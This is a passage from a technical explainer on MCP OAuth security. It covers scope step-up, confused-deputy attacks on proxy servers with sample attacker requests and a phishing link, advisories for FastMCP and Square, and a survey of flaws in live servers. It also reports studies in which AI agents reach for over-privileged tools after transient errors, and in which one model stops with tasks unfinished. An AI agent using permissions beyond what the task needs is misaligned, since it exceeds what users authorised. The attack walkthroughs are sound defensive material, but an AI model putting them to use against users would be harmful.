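The July 2026 text is inconsistent about which earlier scopes the client should carry forward. Its section on selecting scopes refers to "previously granted" scopes, while its step-up procedure refers to "previously requested" ones. A later Model Context Protocol draft keeps "previously requested" in the procedure, and the Agentic AI Foundation also describes the rule as covering requested scopes.

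Suppose Ana approves `files:write` but refuses `files:delete`. A week later she asks her assistant to share a folder, which needs `files:admin`. If the client adds this scope to the ones it previously requested, the new consent page will again include `files:delete`. If the page has a single "Allow" button, she must accept the permission she refused or give up on sharing the folder. If the client adds the scope only to the ones she granted, the page will list only reading, writing and administration.

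Counting granted scopes is the better reading, because the procedure's stated purpose is to preserve permissions the user has already granted, and the later security draft tells clients to remember recent failures so that they don't keep asking for denied scopes. The client can learn what Ana approved because OAuth requires the authorization server to state a token's scopes when they differ from the request. The client could then ask for `files:delete` again only when she starts another operation that needs it.

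### Why the fallback is "everything"

The same security draft warns operators against publishing all their scopes, using wildcards such as `files:*`, or bundling unrelated permissions to avoid later prompts. It still supports the rule that a client without guidance should request every published scope, because MCP clients are general-purpose programs that typically know too little about a service to judge its scopes. Requesting them all lets the authorization server and the user decide during consent.

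Under the fallback, Ana has to decide on these scopes before she has used any tool, and she may not know what `files:admin` allows. The draft lists users abandoning consent as a risk of long scope lists. The document server's operator knows what each tool needs and could put it in one line of the 401 reply, but when the operator leaves it out, Ana has to deal with the result.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about whether clients could choose their own scopes. It includes a table of the published scopes of ten services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, and the operations each scope allows. Its solver uses this table to find the set of scopes that covers a planned task while allowing as few operations as possible. Five language models received the same table and plans. The commercial models found the best set in 70–83 percent of cases and the open ones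 in 20–34 percent.

The commercial models mostly erred by choosing sets of scopes that were too broad. On tasks involving several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed an average of 1.12 times as many operations as necessary, and Qwen3-30B's allowed 2.19 times as many. The solver added only 1–6 percent to the running time. A client with a reliable table of what each scope allows could therefore choose scopes well with ordinary code, but general-purpose clients usually lack such a table.

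But lack of knowledge does not explain every broad request. Zhu and colleagues also found six ready-made connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector asked for scopes covering 50 operations when it needed 32. Those scopes let it change and delete mail, although the interface advertised only reading. ChatGPT's calendar connector asked for 12 operations and needed 5. These figures date from 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

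### When one scope includes another

An authorization server may define broad scopes that include narrower ones. If `files:admin` implies `files:read`, the document server must accept an admin token for reading. The client doesn't need to work out which scopes overlap. Its combined request may contain redundant scopes, which authorization servers typically remove when they issue the token.

A scope's name is a poor guide to which other scopes it includes. Zhu and colleagues found that Outlook's `Mail.Read` allows operations that `Mail.ReadWrite` does not, although its name suggests it is a subset. In Google Calendar, some scopes with longer and apparently narrower names allow more operations than the scope they seem to belong to. A server that compares names could therefore accept a token that lacks the necessary permission or reject one that has it.

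A client may also have no smallest scope to ask for. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed Microsoft's and Google's tables of the permissions that authorise each operation. Xu built tasks from related operations and looked for the smallest sufficient grant for each task, one that allows nothing beyond what every other sufficient grant allows. No such grant existed for 29.8–33.3 percent of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, or for 3.2 percent of the tasks built from Google's resources.

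One of Xu's examples is reading the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Either of two scopes is sufficient. `bigquery` covers 286 operations in 10 services, including 144 that change something, while `cloud-platform.read-only` covers 565 operations in 27 services, including 61 that change something. A user more worried about disclosure than damage would be better off with `bigquery`, and otherwise with the read-only scope. But the server's operator makes this choice for the user, because a 403 reply lists scopes that the client needs together and can't list alternatives. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

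Xu's results are more favourable to step-up itself. In 23,448 simulated Google workflows, a client that took the narrowest sufficient scope at each step got the smallest grant for the whole workflow in 98.8–99.5 percent of cases. Asking in stages therefore worked almost as well as planning everything in advance. Xu generated these workflows from Google's tables, so they may not resemble what agents do in practice.

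### What a scope cannot express

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope specifies a kind of operation but not the particular objects it applies to. For example, `files:read` doesn't specify which files, and a scope for sending mail doesn't specify recipients. Neither scope limits the number of calls, so if an agent copies 4,000 files one at a time, every request is equally valid.

The specification lets a server choose the required scopes based on a call's arguments. This helps with broad categories, such as a folder of contracts, but a separate scope for every file would make the consent page unreadable.

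*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides least privilege for agents into five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what arguments the agent passes, how much data returns to the model, and how much authority the agent gives a sub-agent. Scopes mostly limit which tools will work, so the other levels depend on other controls.

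The document server must therefore make its own checks even when the scope is right. The later security draft lists relying on a token's scopes alone as a common mistake. If the model asks for a payroll file that Ana isn't allowed to open, her token still has the right scope, and a storage API reached through a shared account will not catch the error. The server should confirm that the token has the scope, that Ana may open this particular file, and that the request is within any volume limits.

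*Beyond OAuth* goes further and proposes PAuth, a system that derives the specific operations and their objects from the user's request and approves only those. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and on a separate agent system, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended, and that a request can be ambiguous. For example, "Tidy up the contracts folder" could reasonably mean renaming files or deleting them.

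### Refresh tokens and `offline_access`

A client that renews its access token with a refresh token normally keeps the same scopes, so the accumulated permissions can last for weeks.

Some authorization servers issue refresh tokens to clients that request `offline_access`, a scope defined by OpenID Connect. An MCP client may request it if the authorization server's metadata lists it, but must not assume it will receive a refresh token. The MCP server should leave `offline_access` out of its replies and its own `scopes_supported`, because no tool needs a refresh token to run. If the document server listed it in `scopes_supported`, every client that wasn't told which scopes to request would fall back to asking for long-term access.

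The Agentic AI Foundation presents the rule as support for long-running tasks. An assistant that files contracts overnight needs to renew its token while Ana sleeps, but one that summarises a single clause does not. The client decides whether to ask for a refresh token, and Model Context Protocol's proposal for the rule warns that a malicious client could claim to support refresh tokens just to obtain long-lived ones. The proposal suggests that authorization servers add their own checks, such as a list of trusted domains.

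Step-up does not check whether Ana is still there. WorkOS distinguishes it from asking a person to log in again. A separate standard, RFC 9470, lets a service demand a recent or stronger login, but MCP's authorization rules don't include it. A client can therefore delete the contracts folder with a token it has been renewing for three weeks as easily as with one Ana approved a minute ago, unless the document server adds its own confirmation.

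### What agents do with spare permissions

Excess scopes would matter less if agents left them unused. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, using 544 simulated tasks. Each task offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could do the job alone. In one task, the agent had to record an employee's new manager and could use the normal personnel form or write directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error. Yang and colleagues counted how often an agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

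Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30 percent of tasks. Three, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, stayed below 10 percent. Tool failures made this more common. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but turned to one after one failed tool in 13 tasks and after two in 35.

General safety training did not reliably lower the rate. Training models to refuse harmful requests reduced it from 68.8 to 62.5 percent in one model but raised it from 50.4 to 60.7 percent in another. Training models specifically to choose weaker tools worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9 to 27.0 percent.

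Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same tasks on eight models in October. They added a label to each tool's description giving its type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The rate of over-privileged tool selection fell most in Qwen3.5-397B, from 38.4 to 19.1 percent. Labels with irrelevant information, such as response times, did not reduce the rate in any model.

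However, most of the improvement came from models delaying their use of powerful tools. Four of the six models that clearly improved tended to try each ordinary tool once and then use a powerful one, although a second call to any ordinary tool would have worked. Adding an instruction to prefer the least privilege helped more. With both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B finished 51.1 percent of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8 percent. Caution could also leave tasks unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually reported the errors and stopped, and without any added guidance it completed only about a fifth of the tasks. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels can supplement enforcement but not replace it.

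Xu's experiment with six newer models gives a better picture of their judgement, although it tested a different skill. He showed the models lists of grants that were each sufficient for a task and asked for the one with the least extra authority. They chose a grant that could not be cut down further in 99.0 percent of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1 percent, another grant on the list was at least as good on all four of his risk measures and better on at least one.

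In Yang and Parkinson's tests, the agents were already authorised to use every tool. Narrow scopes change what happens when a model tries to call a powerful one. If Ana's token lacks `files:admin`, the document server returns a 403 and she sees a consent page, whereas a token with all four scopes lets the call succeed and she may never learn of it.

Broad permissions are also common in agent add-ons. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, and confirmed that 6,590 of them (nearly 10 percent) took actions beyond what the user's task required.

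### How often to ask

Narrow scopes protect Ana only if she reads the permission prompts, and Zhu and colleagues warn that people who face too many prompts may approve everything without reading. They simulated three months of Gmail use under MiniScope, which asks the user whenever a task needs a new permission. Between 18 and 60 percent of requests needed a confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

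The later security draft lets the server decide which scopes to name in a 403 reply. The server can name only those needed for the current operation, add related ones that users commonly need together, or include whatever the client may need soon. The draft recommends the second option. The document server could therefore ask for renaming and editing together but keep deletion and administration separate, since Ana will rarely need them and mistakes there are harder to undo.

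A classifier that judges an agent's proposed actions can also reduce the number that users have to approve. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's results for one such classifier, which missed 17 percent of 52 test actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

Time limits also reduce the risk without adding many prompts. MiniScope lets the user allow a permission once, for the current session, or always, and discards session permissions when the session ends. If Ana allowed deletion for one session, she would see one prompt that morning, and her assistant would no longer have the permission the next day.

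## Confused-deputy attacks on proxy servers

If the document server uses the same client ID with the storage provider for every assistant, Ana's consent covers the document server as a whole, not just her own assistant. An attacker can connect another client to the document server and rely on the consent Ana gave months earlier. Ana has to click a link, but not type a password or approve anything.

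### Why proxy servers exist

The specification assumes that an MCP server can send clients to an existing authorization server, where clients it has never seen before can identify themselves. Few providers allow this. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that only 27 of the 660 authorization servers tested (4 percent) supported dynamic client registration. Open registration invites spam, phishing and denial-of-service attacks, and most companies would rather not change a working login system for a new protocol.

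Many MCP servers therefore stand between the assistant and the provider. The operator of the document server registers it once, by hand, with the storage provider and receives a fixed client ID, say `document-server`. The server acts as the authorization server for the assistants that connect to it. Its metadata file lists its own address for logins, and it runs its own registration, login and token endpoints. The storage provider treats it as one ordinary client. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance calls this kind of server a proxy server.

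Ana's first login now contains two OAuth procedures, one inside the other. Her assistant opens her browser at the document server, which redirects it to the storage provider and identifies itself there as `document-server`. Ana logs in and approves. The provider sends a code to the document server, which exchanges it for a storage token, which it keeps. The document server then creates a second code and sends it through the browser to Ana's assistant, which exchanges it for a token that works only at the document server.

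Each token has the right audience, so this design complies with the ban on token passthrough. But every request reaches the storage provider as `document-server`, so the provider can't distinguish one assistant from another.

### The four conditions

According to the Model Context Protocol guidance, the attack is possible when four conditions hold together:

1. The proxy server uses a fixed client ID at the third party's authorization server.
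2. MCP clients can register themselves with the proxy server, and each gets its own client ID.
3. The third party's authorization server remembers the user's first consent, in a browser cookie, and doesn't ask again.
4. The proxy server doesn't properly ask the user to approve each client before it sends the browser to the third party.

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser and receives back with later requests. The third condition is common because it saves users from approving the same application repeatedly.

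### From a link to Ana's files

Ana approved `document-server` in the spring, and the storage provider's cookie is still in her browser. The attacker first registers a client at the document server:

```
POST /register HTTP/1.1
Host: docs.example.com
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "client_name": "Contract Reader",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://attacker.example/cb"]
}
```

The document server returns a new client ID, `c-7731`. The attacker generates a PKCE verifier, keeps it, and builds a link, shown here without the usual web encoding:

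```
https://docs.example.com/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=c-7731
  &redirect_uri=https://attacker.example/cb
  &scope=files:read
  &resource=https://docs.example.com/mcp
  &code_challenge=CHALLENGE_FROM_THE_ATTACKERS_VERIFIER
  &code_challenge_method=S256
```

The attacker emails Ana the link with a message about an overdue invoice, and she clicks it.

1. Her browser opens the document server's authorization page. The client ID exists and the redirect address matches the registered one, so the server accepts the request.
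2. The server has no consent page, so it redirects the browser to the storage provider as `document-server`.
3. The provider finds its cookie, skips its own consent page and redirects the browser back to the document server with a code.
4. The document server exchanges that code for a storage token in Ana's name. It then creates its own code for `c-7731`.
5. The document server redirects the browser to `attacker.example` with the new code.
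6. The attacker exchanges the code, with the verifier, for an access token and calls the document server's tools as Ana.

Ana might notice a few pages flash past, and the attacker's site can end by showing her an invoice.

Every OAuth check passes. The redirect address matches because the attacker registered it. PKCE ties the code to the client that started the flow, which is the attacker's. The token has the right audience, and Ana did approve `document-server`. The document server is the confused deputy because Ana granted it authority for her own assistant, and it uses that authority on behalf of the attacker's client.

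The attacker can use any tool the document server offers within the new token's scopes. The attacker gains more if the server also passes third-party credentials to its clients. In one case that Obsidian Security describes without naming the company, the MCP access token contained the victim's username and access key, so an attacker could have called the API directly.

Removing any one of the four conditions stops this attack:

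| Condition removed | What happens when Ana clicks | What the change requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed client ID | The storage provider sees a client ID that Ana has never approved and asks her | The provider must accept clients it doesn't know |
| Self-registration | The attacker has no client ID with a redirect address at `attacker.example`, so the document server refuses the request | The operator must approve each assistant in advance |
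| Remembered consent | The storage provider asks Ana again | The provider must show the page every time |
| No consent page at the proxy | The document server asks Ana about `c-7731` before it contacts the provider | Ana sees one extra page for each new client |

Removing the third condition helps least. Ana would then see the provider's page, but it would name the document server, which she uses and trusts, so she would have little reason to refuse and the attack could still succeed.

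Deprecating dynamic client registration does not reliably remove the second condition either. A later copy of the Model Context Protocol guidance notes that the attack still applies to proxy servers that support registration. An attacker could also publish a client ID metadata document that lists `attacker.example` as its redirect address. A proxy server that accepts such documents from any website would then treat the attacker's client much like a registered one. Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers*, a developer guide updated in October 2026, turns on metadata documents in its sample code and still asks the user to approve every client. The July 2026 specification is worded more narrowly, requiring proxy servers to get consent for each "dynamically registered" client, but the reason for the rule applies to any client the operator hasn't vetted.

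### Two advisories for FastMCP

FastMCP, a Python library for building MCP servers, includes a ready-made OAuth proxy. GitLab's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* (2025) describes the first of two flaws in it. In the advisory's example, a FastMCP server uses Entra ID, Microsoft's login service for organisations, which doesn't support dynamic client registration. The server lists itself as the authorization server, offers its own registration address and redirects users to Entra ID without asking them to approve the particular client. The flaw affected every version before 2.13.0, and GitLab rates its severity as high, at 8 out of 10.

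Later versions of FastMCP added a consent page, but GCVE's *GHSA-RWW4-4W9C-7733* (2026), published five months after the first advisory, shows how an attacker could get around it. The attacker connects a client to a legitimate FastMCP server that uses GitHub for login. The server shows its consent page to the attacker, who approves. The server then redirects the attacker's browser to GitHub, but the attacker intercepts the redirect and copies its address without following it.

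The attacker sends the copied address to a victim who is logged in to GitHub and has used the same MCP server before. GitHub recognises the application and skips its consent page. The victim's browser returns to the FastMCP server with a valid code, and the server sends a code of its own to the attacker's client. The victim never sees the server's consent page, because the copied address starts at the step after it.

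If this happened at the document server, the attacker would press "Allow" and Ana would supply the login. The server would have a genuine record of consent to `c-7731`, but from the wrong person. A consent page shows only that somebody agreed, so when the browser comes back, the server also has to check that the same browser gave the consent.

The person who reported the flaw tested it only with GitHub. The code that handled the return from login did not check the browser with any provider, so according to the advisory, the flaw affected every provider that can skip its consent page. The advisory does not attribute the flaw to GitHub, because providers often have good reason to skip the page for an application that the user has already approved with the same scopes. FastMCP fixed the flaw in version 3.2.0. The MCP guidance had described the missing check since November 2025, four months before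 the advisory.

Obsidian Security had found the same bypass at the payments company Square in mid-2025. Square's MCP server had its own consent page. The researchers registered a test client, approved it themselves and copied the link that redirected to Square's authorization server. A victim who had previously connected to the server then only had to click the link. The resulting token gave access to a tool that could call Square's API for merchant profiles, transaction histories and bank account details.

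Square had already received a report of the problem and responded by restricting the redirect addresses that new clients could register. It did not apply the restriction to existing clients, so the attack still worked through them. An operator who tightens the registration rules should therefore check existing clients too.

### The required defences

The Model Context Protocol guidance requires a proxy server to keep a list of the client IDs each user has approved and to check it before redirecting the browser to the third party. Recording only that Ana has consented would repeat the storage provider's mistake, because her consent would cover the attacker's client as well as her own. The check must come before the redirect because the provider may send the browser straight back without asking her anything.

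Storing consent for each user is hard because the document server may not know who Ana is until she logs in at the storage provider, which happens after the consent page. A cookie can hold her approvals in the meantime, but it identifies only her browser. The guidance requires the server to either sign the cookie, so that nobody else can add a client to it, or keep the record on the server. The cookie must also name the specific client.

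#### What the page shows

The consent page must show the client's name, the third-party scopes it asks for and the redirect address. The scopes show Ana what access she would be granting. The name is the least reliable of the three, because the client supplies it and an attacker can register under the name of Ana's own assistant. The redirect address is harder to fake, since the attacker needs the authorization code to be sent there. However, Zhou and colleagues found that 72 of the 119 servers they tested did not show this address.

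The page also has to handle these details safely, since Cloudflare warns that every string describing the client can come from the client itself. If the document server copied the name into the page as raw HTML, an attacker could choose a name that hides the redirect address. For a client with a metadata document, Cloudflare's library also returns the document's verified domain, which is better evidence of identity than a name.

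#### Exact redirect addresses

A loose check on redirect addresses would let an attacker exploit stored approvals. Suppose Ana's assistant uses a metadata document, so anyone can copy its client ID. An attacker could build a link with that ID and a redirect address at `attacker.example`. If Ana opened the link and the document server accepted the address, the server would find her earlier approval of the assistant, skip the consent page and send the authorization code to the attacker. The guidance therefore requires the address to match the registered one exactly, with no patterns or wildcards.

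INCIBE's *CVE-2025-4143* (2025) describes a flaw of this kind in Cloudflare's OAuth library, which did not correctly check that a redirect address was on the client's registered list. An attacker could exploit the flaw against people who had already authorised a server built with the library by tricking them into visiting a malicious site.

#### Framing and forged approvals

A website can load another site's page in a frame. In a clickjacking attack, an attacker could place the document server's consent page, made invisible, over a game, so that Ana presses "Allow" when she thinks she is pressing "Play". The document server prevents this by sending a header that tells browsers not to display the page in a frame, using either `X-Frame-Options: DENY` or the newer `frame-ancestors` rule.

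An attacker's site could also try cross-site request forgery, submitting the approval form from Ana's browser without showing her the page. The usual defence is to include in the form an unpredictable value that the attacker's site can't read. In Cloudflare's version, this value is a random handle that works only once, and the server checks it against a cookie. The client ID and redirect address stay on the server, so a forged form can't change them.

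#### A state value set after approval

The `state` value closes the gap in FastMCP's consent page. When Ana presses "Allow", the document server generates a random value, records it and sets a matching cookie in her browser. It then sends the browser to the storage provider with the value in the address. The provider returns the value with its code, and the document server checks that the value matches the cookie. If an attacker had pressed "Allow" and sent Ana the link, the cookie would be in the attacker's browser, not hers, and the document server would refuse to issue a code.

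The Model Context Protocol guidance also requires the server to delete the value after use and to let it expire after a short time, such as ten minutes.

When the server sets the cookie also matters. If the document server set it when the consent page loaded, before Ana had pressed anything, an attacker's site could open the page in her browser to give her the cookie, then send her directly to the storage provider. If the attacker could also predict the `state` value, perhaps because the server built it from the contents of the request, the comparison would succeed without her approval. A random value makes this attack much harder, but setting the cookie only after approval prevents it.

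#### Cookies from a neighbouring site

The comparison doesn't protect Ana if the attacker can put their own cookie in her browser. Browsers normally let a subdomain set cookies for the whole domain, so someone who controls `old-shop.example.com` may be able to set one that `docs.example.com` will read. The attacker approves their own client, keeps the resulting cookie and provider link, plants the cookie through the subdomain, and then sends Ana to the link. The two values match because both come from the attacker.

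Obsidian Security demonstrated this with the MCP server of the website builder Wix. Its consent cookie expired after ten minutes, was sent only over encrypted connections and was hidden from scripts on the page, but any Wix subdomain could overwrite it. The researchers simulated control of a subdomain by changing the address settings on their own machine. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw, such as an abandoned subdomain or one that ran the attacker's scripts.

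The remedy is a cookie name that starts with `__Host-`, because browsers accept such a cookie only from the exact host that will read it. The guidance also requires the setting `SameSite=Lax`. With this setting, the browser doesn't send the cookie with forms that other sites submit, but it does send it when the storage provider redirects Ana back. Under `SameSite=Strict`, the browser wouldn't send the cookie after the redirect either, and the login would fail.

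### Routing data inside the state value

The document server needs `state` for another reason as well. When the storage provider sends a browser back, the server has to know which assistant started the request and where to send the new code. Some servers put this information in the `state` value itself. Decoded, the value for Ana's assistant might be:

```
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
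  "redirect_uri": "http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"
}
```

This way the server doesn't have to store anything, but the value passes through the browser, where whoever started the request can read and change it. Encoding doesn't protect the value because it only changes how the text is written.

An attacker could start a request with a harmless redirect address that passes the registration rules and the consent page. After approving the request, the attacker copies the link that leads to the storage provider, decodes `state`, replaces the redirect address with `https://attacker.example/cb`, encodes it again and sends the link to Ana. If the document server trusts the `state` that comes back, it sends her code to the attacker, because it checked the redirect address only before the attacker changed it.

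Zhou and colleagues found this flaw in a server for managing database projects, whose tools could run queries and change database structure. The server read the altered address from `state` and forwarded the victim's authorization code to it. Of the 81 servers they sampled that pass logins on to another service, 40 carried routing data in `state` and 7 accepted an altered address.

The attack was even simpler at the unnamed company in Obsidian Security's account. Its authorization server treated the MCP server as a trusted application and never asked for consent, and the MCP server had no consent page either. An attacker could write a link to the authorization server with any address in `state`. The attack therefore didn't require two of the four conditions, a client registered by the attacker and earlier consent from the victim.

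The remedy is to send a random value that has no meaning outside the document server and to keep the routing data on the server:

| `state` value | Client | Redirect address | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| `q7Vd2mXe…` | `https://assistant.example/client.json` | `http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback` | 10:10 |
| `Zk40sRwb…` | `c-7731` | `https://attacker.example/cb` | 10:12 |

If anyone alters the value, the server finds no matching row and stops. Signing the routing data would also reveal changes, without requiring storage.

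Neither method is enough without the cookie. The second row is a genuine request that the attacker started and approved, and the attacker can still send its link to Ana. In the Square case, `state` contained the details of the researchers' client, so they didn't need to change it. The table stops an attacker from rewriting a request, but the cookie is needed to stop them from having someone else finish it. Cloudflare's library uses both. One function stores the request and returns a `state` value tied to the browser by a `__Host-` cookie, and another checks the `state` value and the cookie when the browser returns.

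### If the user clicks "Allow" anyway

With all these defences in place, the attacker has to persuade Ana to approve an unfamiliar client on a page that shows where her access will go. This is harder than getting her to click a link, but it is unclear how much harder. Obsidian Security found consent pages that omitted the client's name or redirect address, and warns that users may approve such pages blindly.

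The Hacker News' *The New Phishing Click* (2026) argues that users now click through consent screens as they once did with cookie banners, partly because every new AI agent and productivity tool presents one. Its main example is EvilTokens, a phishing service that compromised more than 340 organisations using Microsoft 365 within five weeks. Targets entered a short code on a genuine Microsoft page and completed their usual login, believing it was routine. The case shows that people will finish a familiar procedure when a message gives them a reason, but not how many would approve a page that named an unfamiliar website as the destination. The article has no figures on how often people refuse.

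The wording of the consent page probably affects Ana's answer. The Hacker News points out that a scope described as "Read your mail" covers every message, attachment and shared thread that the user can open. Ana would understand "Read every file you can open" better than `files:read`. She also arrived from an email without having asked her assistant to connect to anything, which is a clue the page could emphasise. But an attacker can use a plausible client name and a domain such as `docs-example.com`, so the operator shouldn't rely on her attention alone.

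Obsidian Security reports that some MCP servers let clients register only redirect addresses on the user's own machine, links that open a particular desktop application, and addresses on a list of approved domains. If the document server did this, the attacker couldn't register `attacker.example`, and Ana would never see the misleading page. The attacker couldn't use a code sent to her laptop without a program running there. The operator does have to add each domain used by assistants that run on a company's servers to the list. The specification lets authorization servers apply similar rules to the domains of metadata documents.

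Narrow scopes also limit the access a user can grant by mistake. Cloudflare's sample page has a checkbox for each scope, so Ana could allow a new client to read files but not change them. Narrow scopes matter more at a proxy server than at other servers, because the document server's storage token may allow everything that Ana approved in the spring. The document server must therefore itself check the scopes on the attacker's token, and Cloudflare warns that the scope setting in its library does not do this.

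Finally, Ana needs a way to undo the approval. Many of the EvilTokens refresh tokens survived password changes and lasted for weeks or months, until someone revoked them. The document server, acting as the proxy, issued the attacker's token, so changing her storage password might not cancel it. She could withdraw her consent to `document-server` at the storage provider, but this would cut off the attacker only by disabling the server's storage token, which would also disconnect her own assistant. To remove one client and keep the other, she needs the document server to list the clients she has approved and revoke their tokens separately.

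## Fake clients and fake authorization servers

An attacker who wants Ana's contracts can impersonate either the client or the authorization server in her login. A fake client asks her real authorization server for a token and relies on Ana mistaking it for her own assistant. A fake authorization server waits for her real assistant to connect and collects whatever the assistant sends. OAuth gives each side some evidence of the other's identity, but often less than users might assume from a consent page.

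### What a client ID proves

The three registration methods give the authorization server different evidence about the program that wants access.

A pre-registered ID is as trustworthy as the operator's vetting of whoever registered it.

With dynamic registration, the client ID proves only that some program sent a registration request. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol requires clients that register this way to declare whether they are "native" programs on the user's device or "web" applications. Authorization servers that follow OpenID Connect may set different redirect rules for each type. The declaration mainly prevents failed logins, because these servers treat a client that omits it as a web application and may reject its localhost address. An attacker with a website can truthfully declare a web application, so the declaration does not identify the client.

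With a metadata document, the client's ID proves that the publisher controls a web address. An attacker can't add `attacker.example` to the redirect addresses in the assistant's file without breaking into the website that hosts it, but can publish another file on a similar domain with the same client name and logo. The Model Context Protocol proposal for these documents bases trust on the client's domain instead of on earlier registration. In *Weaponize the MCP*, the security blogger hi120ki writes that the documents are not a complete defence against phishing, but that an attacker now needs a domain, whereas previously anyone could register anonymously.

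| Method | What the ID proves | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | The operator accepted this client in advance | Copy a public ID and use it with the client's own redirect addresses |
| Dynamic registration | Somebody sent a registration request | Choose any name, and any redirect address that the server allows |
| Metadata document | The publisher controls the web address in the ID | Copy the ID, as with pre-registration, or publish a lookalike under another domain |

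A client that runs on its maker's own servers can give stronger proof of its identity by publishing a public key with its metadata document and signing its token requests with the matching private key. Somebody who has copied the client's ID then can't redeem a code. This doesn't help Ana's desktop assistant, which can't keep a built-in key secret.

Metadata documents also create a new risk of server-side request forgery, because the authorization server has to fetch a file from an address that an attacker may have chosen.

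### Impersonating a program on localhost

Ana's assistant receives its authorization codes at `http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback`. Every computer uses 127.0.0.1 to refer to itself, so no publisher can own that address, and any program on her laptop can listen there if the port is free.

Suppose Ana has installed a malicious utility. While her assistant is closed, the utility opens her browser at the authorization server with the assistant's public client ID, the assistant's genuine redirect address and a PKCE challenge that the utility generated. The ID and address match the assistant's metadata document, so the consent page displays the assistant's real name and domain. If Ana approves, the browser delivers the code to the utility, which has the verifier and can exchange the code for a token.

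The utility could probably read the files on Ana's laptop anyway, but her contracts are on the storage provider's servers. The token gives the utility access to them, and with a refresh token that access could continue after she uninstalls it.

The Model Context Protocol recommends an extra warning for localhost addresses. It also lets authorization servers require attestation, or evidence of which program is running, but does not specify a method.

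Cloudflare's sample consent page adds the sentence "This sends access to an app on your computer." Ana would see the same sentence for her real assistant, so she can't use it to work out which program is listening. Her best clue is whether she has just asked the assistant to connect to something.

### Authorization servers that don't insist on PKCE

PKCE does help when the real assistant starts the login and a hostile program receives the code, because that program lacks the verifier. A server can undermine this protection in two ways. It can accept login requests that contain no challenge, or it can accept an older method called `plain`, which skips the hash:

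challenge = verifier

With `plain`, anyone who can read the login link has the secret needed to redeem the code. MCP clients must use the hashed method, `S256`, when technically capable. A server can list `S256` in its metadata and still accept requests without a challenge. This doesn't affect clients that always send one, but if a developer forgets to include it, every login still works, so nobody notices the mistake.

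Zhou and colleagues found an MCP server for workspace documents that accepted requests without PKCE and allowed any redirect address in a login link. An attacker could write a link that sent the victim's authorization code to the attacker's website, then redeem the code without a verifier. The flaw is listed publicly as CVE-2025-69898.

The loose redirect check was probably enough by itself to allow the attack. Zhou and colleagues present the case as an open redirect made worse by missing PKCE, but requiring PKCE would not have stopped the attack. The attacker wrote the link and could have included a challenge made from their own verifier, as in the attack on proxy servers.

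### Testing live servers

Zhou and colleagues' study is the first to measure these weaknesses across remote MCP servers. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index services reachable from the internet, and collected 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each an MCP opening message, and 7,973 replied as an MCP server should. A manual check of 100 of these found one that was not an MCP server.

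Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55 percent) let anyone use their tools without authentication, 2,428 (30.45 percent) used OAuth, and the rest relied on fixed tokens or keys. Anonymous access can be reasonable when a server offers only public information. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled appeared to be tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database that its operator had meant to keep internal, and anyone who could reach it could query more than 5,000 records, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

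The survey probably counted some services more than once, because it treated each combination of IP address and port as a separate server. When Zhou and colleagues later examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers by hand, they removed 387 as duplicates.

#### How 2,428 servers became 119

The researchers tested only servers that supported dynamic registration, because they couldn't automate manual registration. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers, 1,118 advertised a registration address. After the duplicates, they removed:

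- 32 servers that turned out to need no authentication
- 316 behind strict company access controls
- 207 that failed to connect or run
- 50 whose registration address didn't work
- 7 that returned a response before the user had done anything

This left 119. The team connected to each with the AI assistant in the code editor Visual Studio Code and recorded the traffic. The team's software then altered the requests, for example by trying to register a malicious redirect address, inventing a client ID, leaving out the PKCE challenge or reusing an authorization code. The researchers used their own accounts and stopped before any step that would have touched other people's data.

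The software raised 379 alerts. The researchers checked each one and confirmed 325. Every server had at least one confirmed flaw. The table gives their counts for the nine types of flaw.

| Flaw | Servers | Share of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can register any redirect address | 114 | 95.8% |
| Accepts logins without PKCE, or with the `plain` method | 81 | 68.1% |
| Consent page doesn't show the redirect address | 72 | 60.5% |
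| Accepts a redirect address that differs from the registered one | 28 | 23.5% |
| Accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 | 10.1% |
| Requires PKCE from clients but omits it at the third party | 12 | 10.1% |
| Accepts altered routing data in `state` | 7 | 5.9% |
| Accepts an authorization code twice | 6 | 5.0% |
| `state` missing, fixed or predictable | 3 | 2.5% |

These counts add up to 335, ten more than the stated total, so at least one of the published figures is slightly off. The difference is too small to affect the pattern.

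#### What the rates mean

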